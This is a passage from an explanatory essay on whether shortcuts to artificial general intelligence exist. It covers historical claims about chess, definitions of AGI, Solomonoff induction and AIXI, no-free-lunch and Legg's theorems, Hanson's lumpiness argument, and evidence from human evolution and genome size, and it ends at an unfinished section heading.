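# Are There Shortcuts to Artificial General Intelligence? The Arguments and the Record of Past Claims

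## What a shortcut to general intelligence would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people do. Researchers have hoped to build one since artificial intelligence began as a field in the 1950s, but they have disagreed about how much work it would take. Some have thought that mastering a single small domain such as chess, or finding a single principle, would lead to most of the other abilities. Others have thought that intelligence consists of so many separate abilities that any approach would take a long time.

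Chess was the early favourite among possible shortcuts to general intelligence. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's 1983 account of the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s, who believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess play would have got to the core of human intellectual behaviour. They thought a few great principles underlay all intelligence and could be isolated in chess as easily as anywhere else, then applied to other work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck remark that it was no use pointing out that some brilliant chess players were otherwise unexceptional and some brilliant people played mediocre chess. Their account is retrospective, but Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, expressed the same belief in 1958, when he wrote that whoever devised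 a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor" (quoted in Ensmenger, 2011, *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?*). Muehlhauser claims only that the belief may have contributed to some of the period's optimism.

In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, the economist described people who see one impressive result and conclude that "if we can do human level anywhere, we can do it everywhere". His example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. He thought people with long experience in the field react differently because they can list the simplifying assumptions that made the success possible.

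### AGI, narrow domain, shortcut

The ambition to build general machine intelligence is older than the term AGI, which Mark Gubrud first used in a 1997 paper for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can serve in essentially any operation that would otherwise need a human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel then used it as the title of a book, whose definition emphasized that an AGI should be able to learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built.

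*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts later definitions by whether the machine must already do the tasks or need only be able to learn them, and by how wide a range of tasks counts. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. François Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Legg and Marcus Hutter define it by how well a system achieves goals across all computable environments, a far wider range than any person could handle.

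Goldfeder and colleagues think the word "general" is a mistake. They see people as specialists in what evolution required of them. Even Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, plays much worse than programs that are not particularly hard to write. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The question of shortcuts matters whichever side is right, because it concerns the range of tasks humans can do, however small a part of all possible tasks that may be.

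Whether AGI has already arrived depends largely on how it is defined. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced its arrival in 2023 because models could already do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), systems in 2025 still fell short of the standard of a well-educated adult, which requires parity across the whole profile of abilities, because they had critical deficits, including in long-term memory. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement specified a definition, a test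 or a threshold. Huang had earlier defined AGI as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, a definition that R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* calls modest. He said there was zero chance that 100,000 such agents would build Nvidia.

A narrow domain is a bounded class of tasks, such as chess or programming, that is small compared with everything people do. A narrow system can have any level of skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, and AlphaGo is a "virtuoso" narrow AI on the scale that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) adopts from researchers at Google DeepMind.

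A shortcut is a route to AGI that requires far less work than building or learning each ability separately, regardless of how much calendar time it takes. If a small team spent twenty years on an algorithm that then spared everyone from building thousands of abilities separately, the team would have found a shortcut. A machine that learned the same abilities one by one from examples would not have taken a shortcut, even if it finished in a month.

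### Four claims that often run together

The test claim is that anything that masters a given domain must already be generally intelligent. Simon's sentence about the chess machine comes close to it, and researchers later coined the word "AI-complete" for tasks thought to be of this kind. A single counterexample refutes it, and chess has one in the programs that can only play chess. In a vaguer domain, a defender can always reply that the machine has not really mastered it, so the claim has content only if someone defines mastery beforehand. Even a true test claim does not provide a shortcut on its own, because mastering the domain then takes all the work that general intelligence takes. Anyone who saw chess as a shortcut also had to believe that chess would be manageable.

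According to the transfer claim, what a system learns in one domain carries over to most others. A model trained further on mathematics, for instance, would also get better at diagnosing illness and drafting contracts. Researchers can test this by comparing two systems that differ only in the extra mathematics training. If that training brings no gain outside mathematics, or a gain only in neighbouring fields such as physics, the claim fails for mathematics. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, called transfer to new situations an open problem with its own research field, though she wrote before the present generation of systems. Feigenbaum and McCorduck describe transfer by researchers, who would find the principles in chess and apply them elsewhere themselves. A chess program that can only play chess does not refute this version, but a record showing that the methods of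 computer chess proved of little use outside games would be evidence against it.

The bootstrap claim says that skill in one domain lets a system acquire the remaining abilities by itself. The mathematician I. J. Good gave an early example in 1959. He said that once somebody had designed a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, it could work on designing a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Muehlhauser also quotes the steps Good set out in 1962: build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, spend many times as much to reach that of a human baby, go slightly further to "the baby Newton", educate the result, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978, but by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. The missed dates count against his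 timetable but barely against the claim itself, because nobody had built the machine that was to start the process. That machine was also supposed to have fairly broad abilities already, whereas bolder versions of the claim start from a narrower skill such as programming. Strong evidence against any version would be a system that excels at the starting skill, has had ample opportunity to improve itself, and still gains new abilities only when people supply them.

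Special sauce is a single principle, algorithm or architecture that someone says is most of what general intelligence needs. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came close to proposing one in their physical symbol system hypothesis, which holds that a machine that manipulates symbols, roughly a digital computer, has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Read strictly, this is a weaker claim than special sauce, because a symbol system could have sufficient means and still need a million separately written rules. People who believe in special sauce also think that little work would remain once the principle was in place. There would be evidence against that belief if a capable system worked almost as well after its builders replaced the principle with something else, or if systems built on the principle kept needing more pieces.

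Each of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. A machine expert at writing learning programs might know nothing of law, so its skill would not transfer, but it might still write a program that learned law, which would be a bootstrap. A special sauce might exist even if no single domain leads researchers to it.

### The long-route view

The opposing position is that intelligence consists of many separate abilities and pieces of knowledge, so no small step yields most of it. Hanson holds this view partly because he thinks most useful tools are specific. He argues that intelligence could be simple if it had ten pieces, each of them large, but not if it had 100,000. The disagreement is partly about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones.

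Others have reached similar views by studying minds. At a 2021 workshop summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), the complexity scientist David Krakauer described intelligence as acquiring representations and rules, often from a community, that help to solve problems. His example was people who compete at solving Rubik's cubes and pass their techniques on. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said there that real agents face problems that no single rule of thumb can solve, and that intelligence is the capacity to choose wisely among a large stock of such rules. His account requires a large stock of rules, as the long-route view does, but if the capacity to choose among them turned out to be simple, that capacity would be a fair candidate for special sauce.

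A long list of abilities does not establish the view, because a single mechanism could in principle produce them all. Burnell and colleagues, for example, divide cognition into ten faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and suppose that a system with a marked weakness in any of them would probably fail at some tasks that most people can do. They leave open how a system achieves each faculty.

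The view also implies less about dates than its defenders sometimes suggest. In 2019 Hanson expected human-level AI to take at least another century, but that estimate also depends on how fast he thought the pieces would arrive. Many small pieces can arrive quickly if thousands of people work on them in parallel, or if one training method produces many of them together. A single change that greatly improved performance on a wide range of unrelated tasks and left little to add would count against the long-route view. Hanson said he could change his mind if there were evidence of large single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, or of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

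Defenders of the long route often accuse their opponents of the first-step fallacy, the mistake of taking early success as evidence that the same path leads to the final goal. Mitchell traces the term to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and, after him, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared such reasoning to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Where the accusation is correct, it removes a reason for optimism but isn't evidence that the path fails.

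### Narrow in form, wide in content

Chess is small in every respect, with one board, a few rules and a result that anybody can check. Language is harder to classify, which matters because the most capable general systems today grew out of language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further afterwards. This task is as uniform as chess, because the model always predicts what comes next and the original text shows whether the prediction was right. But predicting the next word after "the capital of Peru is" requires geography, predicting the next figure in a worked sum requires arithmetic, and predicting the next line of a quarrel in a novel requires some grasp of why people quarrel.

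Musser reports that Agüera y Arcas calls language "AGI-complete" and argues that a machine that masters it gains a much broader capacity. But patients who lose the ability to speak or understand words after brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly.

"Small domain" is therefore ambiguous, because a domain can be small in form or in content. Language is small in form, so a machine that became general by learning language would have done so through a small domain in that sense. But the content of language is nearly as wide as human life, so a machine that learns it may be learning the separate abilities after all, from a source that happens to contain them. The wider a domain's content, the more plausible the test claim becomes and the less work the supposed shortcut saves.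 Programming is somewhat similar, since a payroll program has a strict form but whoever writes it has to know how people get paid.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes these values gradually to bring the outputs closer to what the trainers want. Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model, in which it predicts text from an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training, and anyone who credits a gain to a new idea has to check first that extra compute did not produce it.

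A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Mitchell objects that researchers name benchmarks after broad abilities, such as reading comprehension, when the tasks cover only a limited version of the ability and sometimes let a machine succeed by using statistical quirks in the questions. Burnell and colleagues add that a system may have seen the answers to a public test during training. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with an adapter that kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The organisers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

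Different kinds of evidence bear on different claims. A theoretical argument can show that a simple principle of general intelligence exists on paper, but leave open whether any real machine could use it. Human brains and their evolution are the only finished example of general intelligence, and they provide evidence about how many parts it took, although engineers need not follow the same route. When a project built on one idea fails, that is evidence against the idea as its builders pursued it, with the computers they had. Controlled experiments are the best source on transfer and special sauce, because researchers can add one training domain or perform an ablation, which removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. They mostly do this on systems far smaller than the leading ones, and the results may change with size. A current system can refute a test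 claim by mastering a domain and failing elsewhere, but a system trained on almost everything reveals little about which ingredient produced its abilities. Scored predictions show how well enthusiasts and sceptics have judged such matters before, and so how far to trust their confidence when other evidence is thin.

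## Theoretical arguments on whether intelligence is simple

An exact description of an ideal learner, only a few lines long, has existed since the 1960s. It is the best theoretical reason to expect that general intelligence rests on a simple principle. But no computer can run this ideal learner, so the theoretical dispute is largely about how much more complicated a learner must be when its time and memory are limited.

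### An ideal learner on paper

Ray Solomonoff, who founded the field of algorithmic information theory, published the description in 1964. He wanted to work out how to continue a sequence from its beginning, which is difficult because many rules fit any beginning. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of 2, 4, 6, 8. Almost everyone continues with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also yields those four numbers and then gives 58. People choose 10 because its rule is simpler, a preference known as Occam's razor.

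Solomonoff gave this preference a mathematical form. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly can't be produced by a program much shorter than the record itself. Solomonoff induction considers every program whose output begins with the data so far, gives a program of length l the weight 2^(−l), and predicts the next symbol by a weighted vote. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a 20-bit program counts about a million times as much as a 40-bit one. The method keeps every explanation that fits the data, a principle that *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) traces to Epicurus.

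*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents Solomonoff's method as Bayesian reasoning, which revises probabilities as evidence arrives, applied to every hypothesis a computer could express. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method's predictions converge on the best possible ones for any source of data that a program can describe, including sources that involve chance. The total expected error over an infinite sequence stays below a limit that rises with the complexity of the source, so the method learns simple sources quickly.

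Solomonoff's predictor could not be run even with unlimited computing time, because some candidate programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify them all. Solomonoff later showed that any predictor with the same guarantee must also be incomputable. Programs can approximate his weights, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) describes a problem with relying on these approximations. The weights depend on the choice of programming language, and defenders usually reply that predictors built on different languages come to agree as data accumulate. The computable approximations do not always come to agree, so defenders who rely on them cannot give that reply.

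Legg and Hutter extended the idea from predicting to acting. They define the intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule that chooses the next action from the history so far. An environment μ answers each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so the factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

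Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because chess is one environment among infinitely many and carries a small weight. Legg and Hutter show that a crude program scores higher if it just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. AIXI gets the highest possible score. It is a theoretical agent that weighs all environments as Solomonoff did and always takes the action with the greatest expected reward, and it is as incomputable as Solomonoff's predictor. The framework also assumes that a computer could in principle simulate the world, which is reasonable because no known law of physics rules it out.

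AIXI shows that one short principle can in theory cover every task a computer can pose, but not that a practical program can be short. A brief chess program that followed every line of play to the end would play perfectly, but it would take far too long to choose its first move. Legg and Hutter also write that they do not care whether a high score on their intelligence measure, Υ, comes from a clever algorithm or a gigantic table of prepared answers. A machine with a million separately built skills could therefore score as well as one with a single principle. They don't know how people would score. Much of the human brain specialises in handling the human senses, and they suspect that some learning algorithms might do better than people. AGI needs only the human range of tasks, so it may be a rather different target from a high Υ.

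### Compression and the bitter lesson

Predicting data well and compressing it well are mathematically the same task. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability p, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to record that symbol, which is one bit for a probability of a half and about ten bits for one in a thousand. Better predictions therefore mean a smaller file. Using their knowledge of language and the world, people can predict English well enough to compress it to about one bit per character. In 2006 Hutter founded a prize for compressing a 100-megabyte extract of Wikipedia, reasoning that a program can do this very well only if it has a good model of English and of the world.

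That reasoning supports using compression as a test of intelligence. Legg and Hutter mention two objections: a powerful compressor might be hard to turn into a general AI, and much of what a young child knows about getting around in the world would be little help in compressing an encyclopedia. The equivalence is a theorem, and it supports the hope that one simple objective can drive the learning of very different things. But a compressor saves bits on the boiling point of ethanol only if it has that fact or can derive it, and it may need a great many such facts.

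The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a more practical case in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Drawing on seventy years of AI research, he argued that search and learning, general methods that exploit growing computing power, eventually beat methods that build in researchers' own understanding of a domain. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He called the lesson bitter because built-in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers who supply it.

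Sutton's approach needs only more computation, whereas Solomonoff's needs more than any machine could have. Sutton assumes that computation keeps getting cheaper, and his examples are all tasks that supply either plenty of data or a clear score. His lesson is a generalisation from history and has no deadline, so wherever expert knowledge still wins, its defenders can say that general methods have not overtaken it yet. Sutton thought the contents of minds were hopelessly complex, and concluded that builders should supply only the methods for discovering that complexity. He therefore agrees with the long-route view that a mind contains a great deal, but disagrees that people have to put it there. His approach is a shortcut only if the learner acquires many abilities together rather than one by one.

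### No free lunch

The best-known theorems against a universal learner are the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, partly with William Macready. The theorems show that every learning algorithm does equally well on cases it has not seen, averaged over all possible problems with each weighted equally. Suppose an algorithm has to label three new objects "yes" or "no". There are eight possible sets of correct labels. If all eight are equally likely whatever the algorithm saw before, any set of guesses gets one and a half right on average, so a method that always predicts the opposite of what past cases suggest does as well as one that learns from them.

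Bruce Edmonds concluded from the no free lunch theorem that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure, because they don't weight all environments equally. Equal weighting is also a strange assumption about the real world, since nearly all possible data look like noise. With any given compression method, fewer than one in a thousand strings of bits can be shortened by more than ten bits, yet ordinary software can often halve the size of a text file. Goldblum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure and that neural networks suit this structure well.

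The theorems do show that a learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to favour some explanations before it has seen the data, but not whether it needs one bias or thousands. Goldblum and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a single bias, the preference for simplicity, is enough to learn from data that have a simple source. Someone who doubts that there is a shortcut can answer that such a learner would be slow, and that learning faces, grammar and the behaviour of falling objects as quickly as a child does takes a separate bias for each. That may be true, but the theorems can't support it, because they average over all possible worlds and the claim is about the speed of learning in this one.

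### Why powerful predictors cannot be simple

Shane Legg himself published a more troublesome result in 2006. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* he asked whether any computable prediction method could be as elegant and general as Solomonoff's. He allowed predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and counted a predictor as successful on a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes.

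His theorem concerns the set of all computable sequences of zeros and ones with Kolmogorov complexity of at most n. If a computable predictor p can learn to predict every sequence in this set, then its own Kolmogorov complexity, K(p), is greater than n − c, where c is a constant that does not depend on n. A predictor that can learn to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must therefore be at least about that complex itself.

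The proof constructs, for any predictor, a sequence that the predictor gets wrong at every step. A program runs the predictor, prints the opposite of the predicted symbol, and repeats this with the longer sequence. Since the program consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, the sequence it prints is hardly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. If a predictor succeeds on every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than n, and so the predictor must be too, give or take the constant. Adding chance to the predictor does not help, because the program can print whichever symbol the predictor assigns the lower probability.

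Legg also proved that predictors only slightly more complex than n exist. Each additional bit of range requires roughly one additional bit of predictor, which looks very much like the long-route view in mathematical form. But a predictor with a complexity of a million bits, far too complex to count as an elegant theory, would fit in 125 kilobytes, a small program by modern standards.

Legg's later results weaken the argument further. He showed that one simple predictor can learn every sequence for which some program, from some point on, always reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps. After seeing n symbols, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and uses the first one whose output matches to predict the next symbol. Therefore, only sequences that no program can produce this quickly can require a complex predictor. If the hundredth symbol of a sequence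 takes 2^100 steps, a machine that performs a billion billion steps per second needs about 40,000 years to reach it. Legg calls such sequences practically impossible to compute. Unless nature performs computations far beyond any known machine, people do not encounter them in real data.

This doesn't save the idea that intelligence has a simple core, because the fixed predictor is impractical. After a hundred symbols it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each. Legg recognised that a realistic theory would have to limit the resources of both the predictor and whatever generates the data, and he expected that problem to be much harder to analyse. Even under those limits, anyone who can run a practical predictor can also generate a sequence that defeats it, with little extra computation. But this requires an opponent with a copy of the predictor, and the weather, for example,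 doesn't change in response to forecasts. Poker players, fraudsters and financial traders come closer to the worst case, so the theorem has some bearing on competition and very little on most science or everyday work.

Legg also proved that, above some value of n, no proof can establish that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to complexity n. He put that value at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system, and concluded that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This limit too concerns proofs of success on every sequence. An engineer can test whether a machine works well on the sequences that actually occur without such a proof.

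### One mechanism or many

Psychologists have similarly argued about how many abilities make up human intelligence. Legg and Hutter recount that Louis Thurstone proposed seven primary mental abilities and that J. P. Guilford proposed 120, later raised to 150. Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others, and attributed this to a general factor he called g. But this correlation concerns differences between people. If everyone had the same thousand mental parts, and good health or schooling improved them all together, the scores would still correlate. Legg and Hutter likewise consider g compatible with intelligence having many aspects.

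Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind* is the fullest version of the idea that intelligence has many parts. Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described the mind as a large collection of small processes, or agents, each of which does something that requires no intelligence. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent for building relies on agents for starting, adding and stopping. The agent for adding relies on others for finding, grasping and placing a block, and these rely on further agents in turn. Minsky held that the power of intelligence comes from this diversity, not from any single perfect principle.

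The book describes the view vividly, but it does not estimate the number of agents or prove that a mind needs them. It also describes a finished mind, so Minsky could be right about the parts and Sutton right about how to produce them. Evidence against a simple core would have to show that people must design many of the agents separately because learning cannot practically produce them.

Seymour Papert, who had worked on these ideas with Minsky, applied a similar view to AI research in "One AI or Many?", his essay in Daedalus' *Artificial Intelligence* (1988). Allen Newell then thought that rules in a special kind of program could express all knowledge, while the connectionists expected networks of neuron-like units to provide universal mechanisms. Papert thought both were making the same mistake, because a mechanism common to all mental activities would not explain those activities, just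 as an account of how life began does not explain why tigers have stripes. He wanted researchers to study how falling in love differs from playing chess, and to ask which tasks any given machine is good for.

His example was a small network that took 2,232 rounds of training to learn to tell whether two binary inputs were different. The task combines two simpler ones, recognising one-zero and recognising zero-one, and each is much easier to learn alone. Papert and Minsky had proved that, for some tasks, combining them in one simple network can take more resources than learning them separately, by an arbitrarily large factor. This is a theoretical reason to doubt the transfer claim, since adding a task to a shared mechanism can make learning harder. But their proof covered only a restricted class of networks and, like Legg's theorem, did not establish how often such cases occur.

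Papert also suspected that connectionism rested on toy problems and that its networks would scale badly. The language models that grew out of neural networks show he was wrong. His point about explanation is still sound, but it matters less for shortcuts than he might have wished, because if a single mechanism can learn to do both tasks, its builders don't need to understand the difference between them.

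### Tools and lumpiness

Hanson argues from economic life that intelligence has many pieces. He told AI Impacts that in schools, jobs, firms and whole nations, most of the value of useful knowledge lies in many specific tools, and relatively little in the most general ones. If a typical innovation improves one tool by some percentage, and most tools are small, most innovations will be small too. For example, the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the largest jumps were a small part of the total gain. Similarly, in every academic field, a few papers collect very many citations but account for a relatively small share of the total. This is true even in mathematics, which people like to see as resting on a few powerful results.

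He suspects that people who expect a simple core are picturing someone like the mathematician John von Neumann, whose superiority seems to require about five improvements rather than 100,000. This is a plausible explanation of a bias, but it isn't evidence about intelligence.

Citations undercount the largest ideas, because scientists stop citing an idea once everyone knows it, and few physicists cite Newton. The citation pattern is also identical in every field, so it may reflect how academics cite more than how ideas differ in value. Hanson allows that lumpiness may vary between fields in some more fundamental sense. There is also no obvious way to divide credit among the tools he discusses, because much of the value of general tools such as arithmetic and writing comes from their use within specific ones. He anticipates the reply that researchers have found only small lumps because they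 haven't yet reached the big one, and he asks what reason there is to believe it exists.

Suppose that 1,000 ideas contribute to intelligence, ranked from most valuable (k = 1) to least valuable (k = 1,000).

| Value of the kth idea | Share of the best idea | Share of the best ten | Ideas needed for 90% of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/k | 13% | 39% | about 470 |
| Proportional to 1/k² | 61% | 94% | 6 |

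The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Both rows fit Hanson's description of a few large items and a long tail of small ones, but the first suggests a long route and the second a shortcut. The dispute is over which distribution intelligence follows. The number of ideas matters less than one might expect. With 100,000 ideas instead of 1,000, the best idea's share falls to about 8% in the first row and stays at 61% in the second.

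The example also assumes that the values add up. Hanson points out that large insights usually need many small ones before they work at all, in which case the best idea may be worth little until the others are found. Having 94% of the value is also not the same as having AGI, because the missing 6% might include an ability such as remembering instructions from the previous week.

Hanson proposed measuring the curve by building systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort, to find out whether a better architecture improves performance by 1%, by 10% or by a factor of 100. As an AI researcher, he had noticed that papers presented each system's architecture as a diagram of boxes, although the performance of good systems seemed to come mostly from the hard work of filling in the boxes. Later measurements of what single algorithms contribute come close to the test he proposed.

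### The "one algorithm" argument

If intelligence is simple, researchers might find it in very few steps, perhaps one, and if it is also valuable, each step would bring enormous progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls this the "one algorithm" argument and gives three reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple. First, evolution produced it relatively quickly. Second, the mental moves used in Go might be nearly all that a wide range of intellectual work requires, given some way to handle many different contexts. Third, deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, might already be the algorithm and need only adjustment and more hardware.

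Universal computation is another analogy. A machine needs only a tiny set of instructions to be able to run any program, and one just short of that threshold can't run them all, so generality in computing required only a simple mechanism and came all at once. But, as with Newell and Simon's symbol systems, most of the work remained, because people still had to write every program.

AI Impacts answers the argument with a base rate. It defines a discontinuity as an advance that lifts some measure of performance well above its past trend, and measures its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. For instance, the ratings of chess programs jumped in 2007 by slightly more than five years' worth of progress. Jumps of more than ten years appear to be rare in any technology, and the organisation had verified only about five. People have invented many simple things before, so simplicity alone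 can't make such jumps likely. The claim that intelligence is simpler than all earlier inventions needs a strong reason, and AI Impacts knew of none. It would find the argument compelling if someone supplied that reason and also showed that very simple innovations tend to cause jumps.

The base rate is good evidence against expecting a sudden leap, at least on measures that people were already tracking. It is weaker evidence against a shortcut, because a simple idea can take effect gradually. A method may at first need too much computing power to show its value, then improve steadily for decades as hardware gets cheaper. If deep learning is already the one algorithm, performance could improve smoothly all the way to AGI, and the route would still be a shortcut as long as little besides hardware had to be added.

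## Evidence from brains and human evolution

People who hope for a shortcut often cite human evolution, because so little seems to separate a human brain from a chimpanzee's.

### Humans and chimpanzees

The argument has three premises. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, which is recent given that the first animals with brains appeared more than 500 million years ago. The two species' brains still share most of their architecture, although the human brain is about three times as large. Yet humans have built computers and gone to the Moon, while chimpanzees use sticks to fish for termites. A small change therefore seems to have turned an ape's brain into a general intelligence, so a small change might also make a machine generally intelligent.

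Hanson accepts the second premise. He told AI Impacts that chimpanzee and human brains look much the same in fine detail and seem to differ mostly in the relative emphasis of their parts. He also thinks one change probably mattered most, because a series of independent, unusual changes is unlikely in such a short time. He concedes more here than one would expect from his argument from tools.

But the argument covers only the step from ape to human. Evolution had already taken hundreds of millions of years to produce an ape's brain that could see, climb, remember and manage relations with other apes. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, which is that computers struggle with things people find easy, such as moving around, and do much better at things people find hard, such as chess. They explain it by the importance of the easy skills for survival. Hanson said in 2019 that researchers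 could not yet build a machine that solved all the small, messy problems an insect solves, even with as much computing power as an insect has. If reaching an ape's abilities is most of the work, a small step from ape to human doesn't make the whole process short.

Size is the most obvious difference between the two brains, so some people expect extra hardware to bring disproportionately large gains in machines too. AI Impacts replies that if adding hardware were such a cheap way to improve machines, developers would be using enormous amounts of it well before machines reached human level. Like the rarity of sudden jumps in technology, this counts against a sudden leap to human level but not against a gradual shortcut.

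AI Impacts also objects that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, not for the skills humans are unusually good at. By the standard of such success, humans may not be much further ahead of earlier hominids than those hominids were of other animals. Selecting directly for science and engineering might have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were somewhat worse than people at both. AI developers aim directly at such skills, so they might see steady progress where evolution produced a jump.

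Nobody knows whether a chimpanzee-sized brain could do science, so this reply is speculative. It also partly supports the other side. If selection for finding food and allies produced mathematics as a by-product, then mathematics and everyday problem-solving probably share many of the same mechanisms, as the transfer claim predicts.

### Accumulated culture

Hanson attributes the gap in achievements to cultural evolution, the accumulation of useful discoveries as people learn from one another. He thinks that an individual human without culture would not be much more capable than a chimpanzee. To pick up a technique, a person has to watch someone else, map the movements onto their own body, and have enough fine control to repeat them. Chimpanzees are not quite good enough at this, and modest improvements could have carried humans past a threshold. Language helped, partly because human mouths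 can control sounds more precisely, but Hanson suspects that human culture was already evolving faster than that of many other animals before language appeared.

A simple calculation shows why a modest improvement could matter so much. Suppose each generation invents one technique and passes on a fixed share of everything it knows. If the share is 50%, the stock of techniques levels off at 2. With equally clever inventors, it levels off at 10 if the share is 90% and at 100 if it is 99%, and it grows without limit if copying is perfect.

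On this account, the difference between a termite stick and a Moon rocket comes mostly from the work of a great many people over thousands of years. The change in the brain may have been small, but it only allowed humans to begin accumulating knowledge. A machine with the same change would still need that knowledge, though it could learn much of it from books instead of rediscovering it.

Culture can't be the whole explanation, because somebody had to invent each technique before others could copy it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, mentions children who grew up without exposure to a grammatical language and created one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. Their minds evidently supplied something that nobody had taught them. But they created the language together, so the case doesn't show what one person could do alone. AI Impacts lists two open questions: on which measures individual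 humans are radically superior to apes, and how much of human success that superiority explains.

### What fits in a genome

Byrnes, who works on AI safety by studying how brains learn, also argues that whatever algorithm the brain uses must be simple enough to fit in the human genome. The genome has about three billion letters, each of which can take four values, so it holds roughly 750 megabytes.

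An adult brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections between nerve cells. Even if the genome did nothing but specify these connections, it would have only one bit for about every 17,000 of them, so it cannot list them individually. Rules of growth and learning must produce nearly all of the detail. This is good evidence against any version of the long-route view in which a designer has to specify every ability in full.

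The genome's size is much weaker evidence that the rules are few. If its 750 megabytes were divided among the 100,000 pieces of intelligence in Hanson's example, each piece would get 7,500 bytes, enough for a small program. A commenter on Byrnes's essay estimates that only about one megabyte of the genome codes for the brain. That would leave ten bytes for each of 100,000 pieces, too little for much of a mechanism, but 50,000 bytes for each of twenty. The argument may therefore rule out an enormous number of elaborate parts, but it doesn't show whether there is one great principle or a few dozen.

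The same commenter adds that people may take a long time to work out how the brain works, even if its description is short. The genome is short partly because living cells already contain the machinery that carries out its instructions, much as a bread recipe can be short because the cook has an oven.

### One algorithm for the cortex

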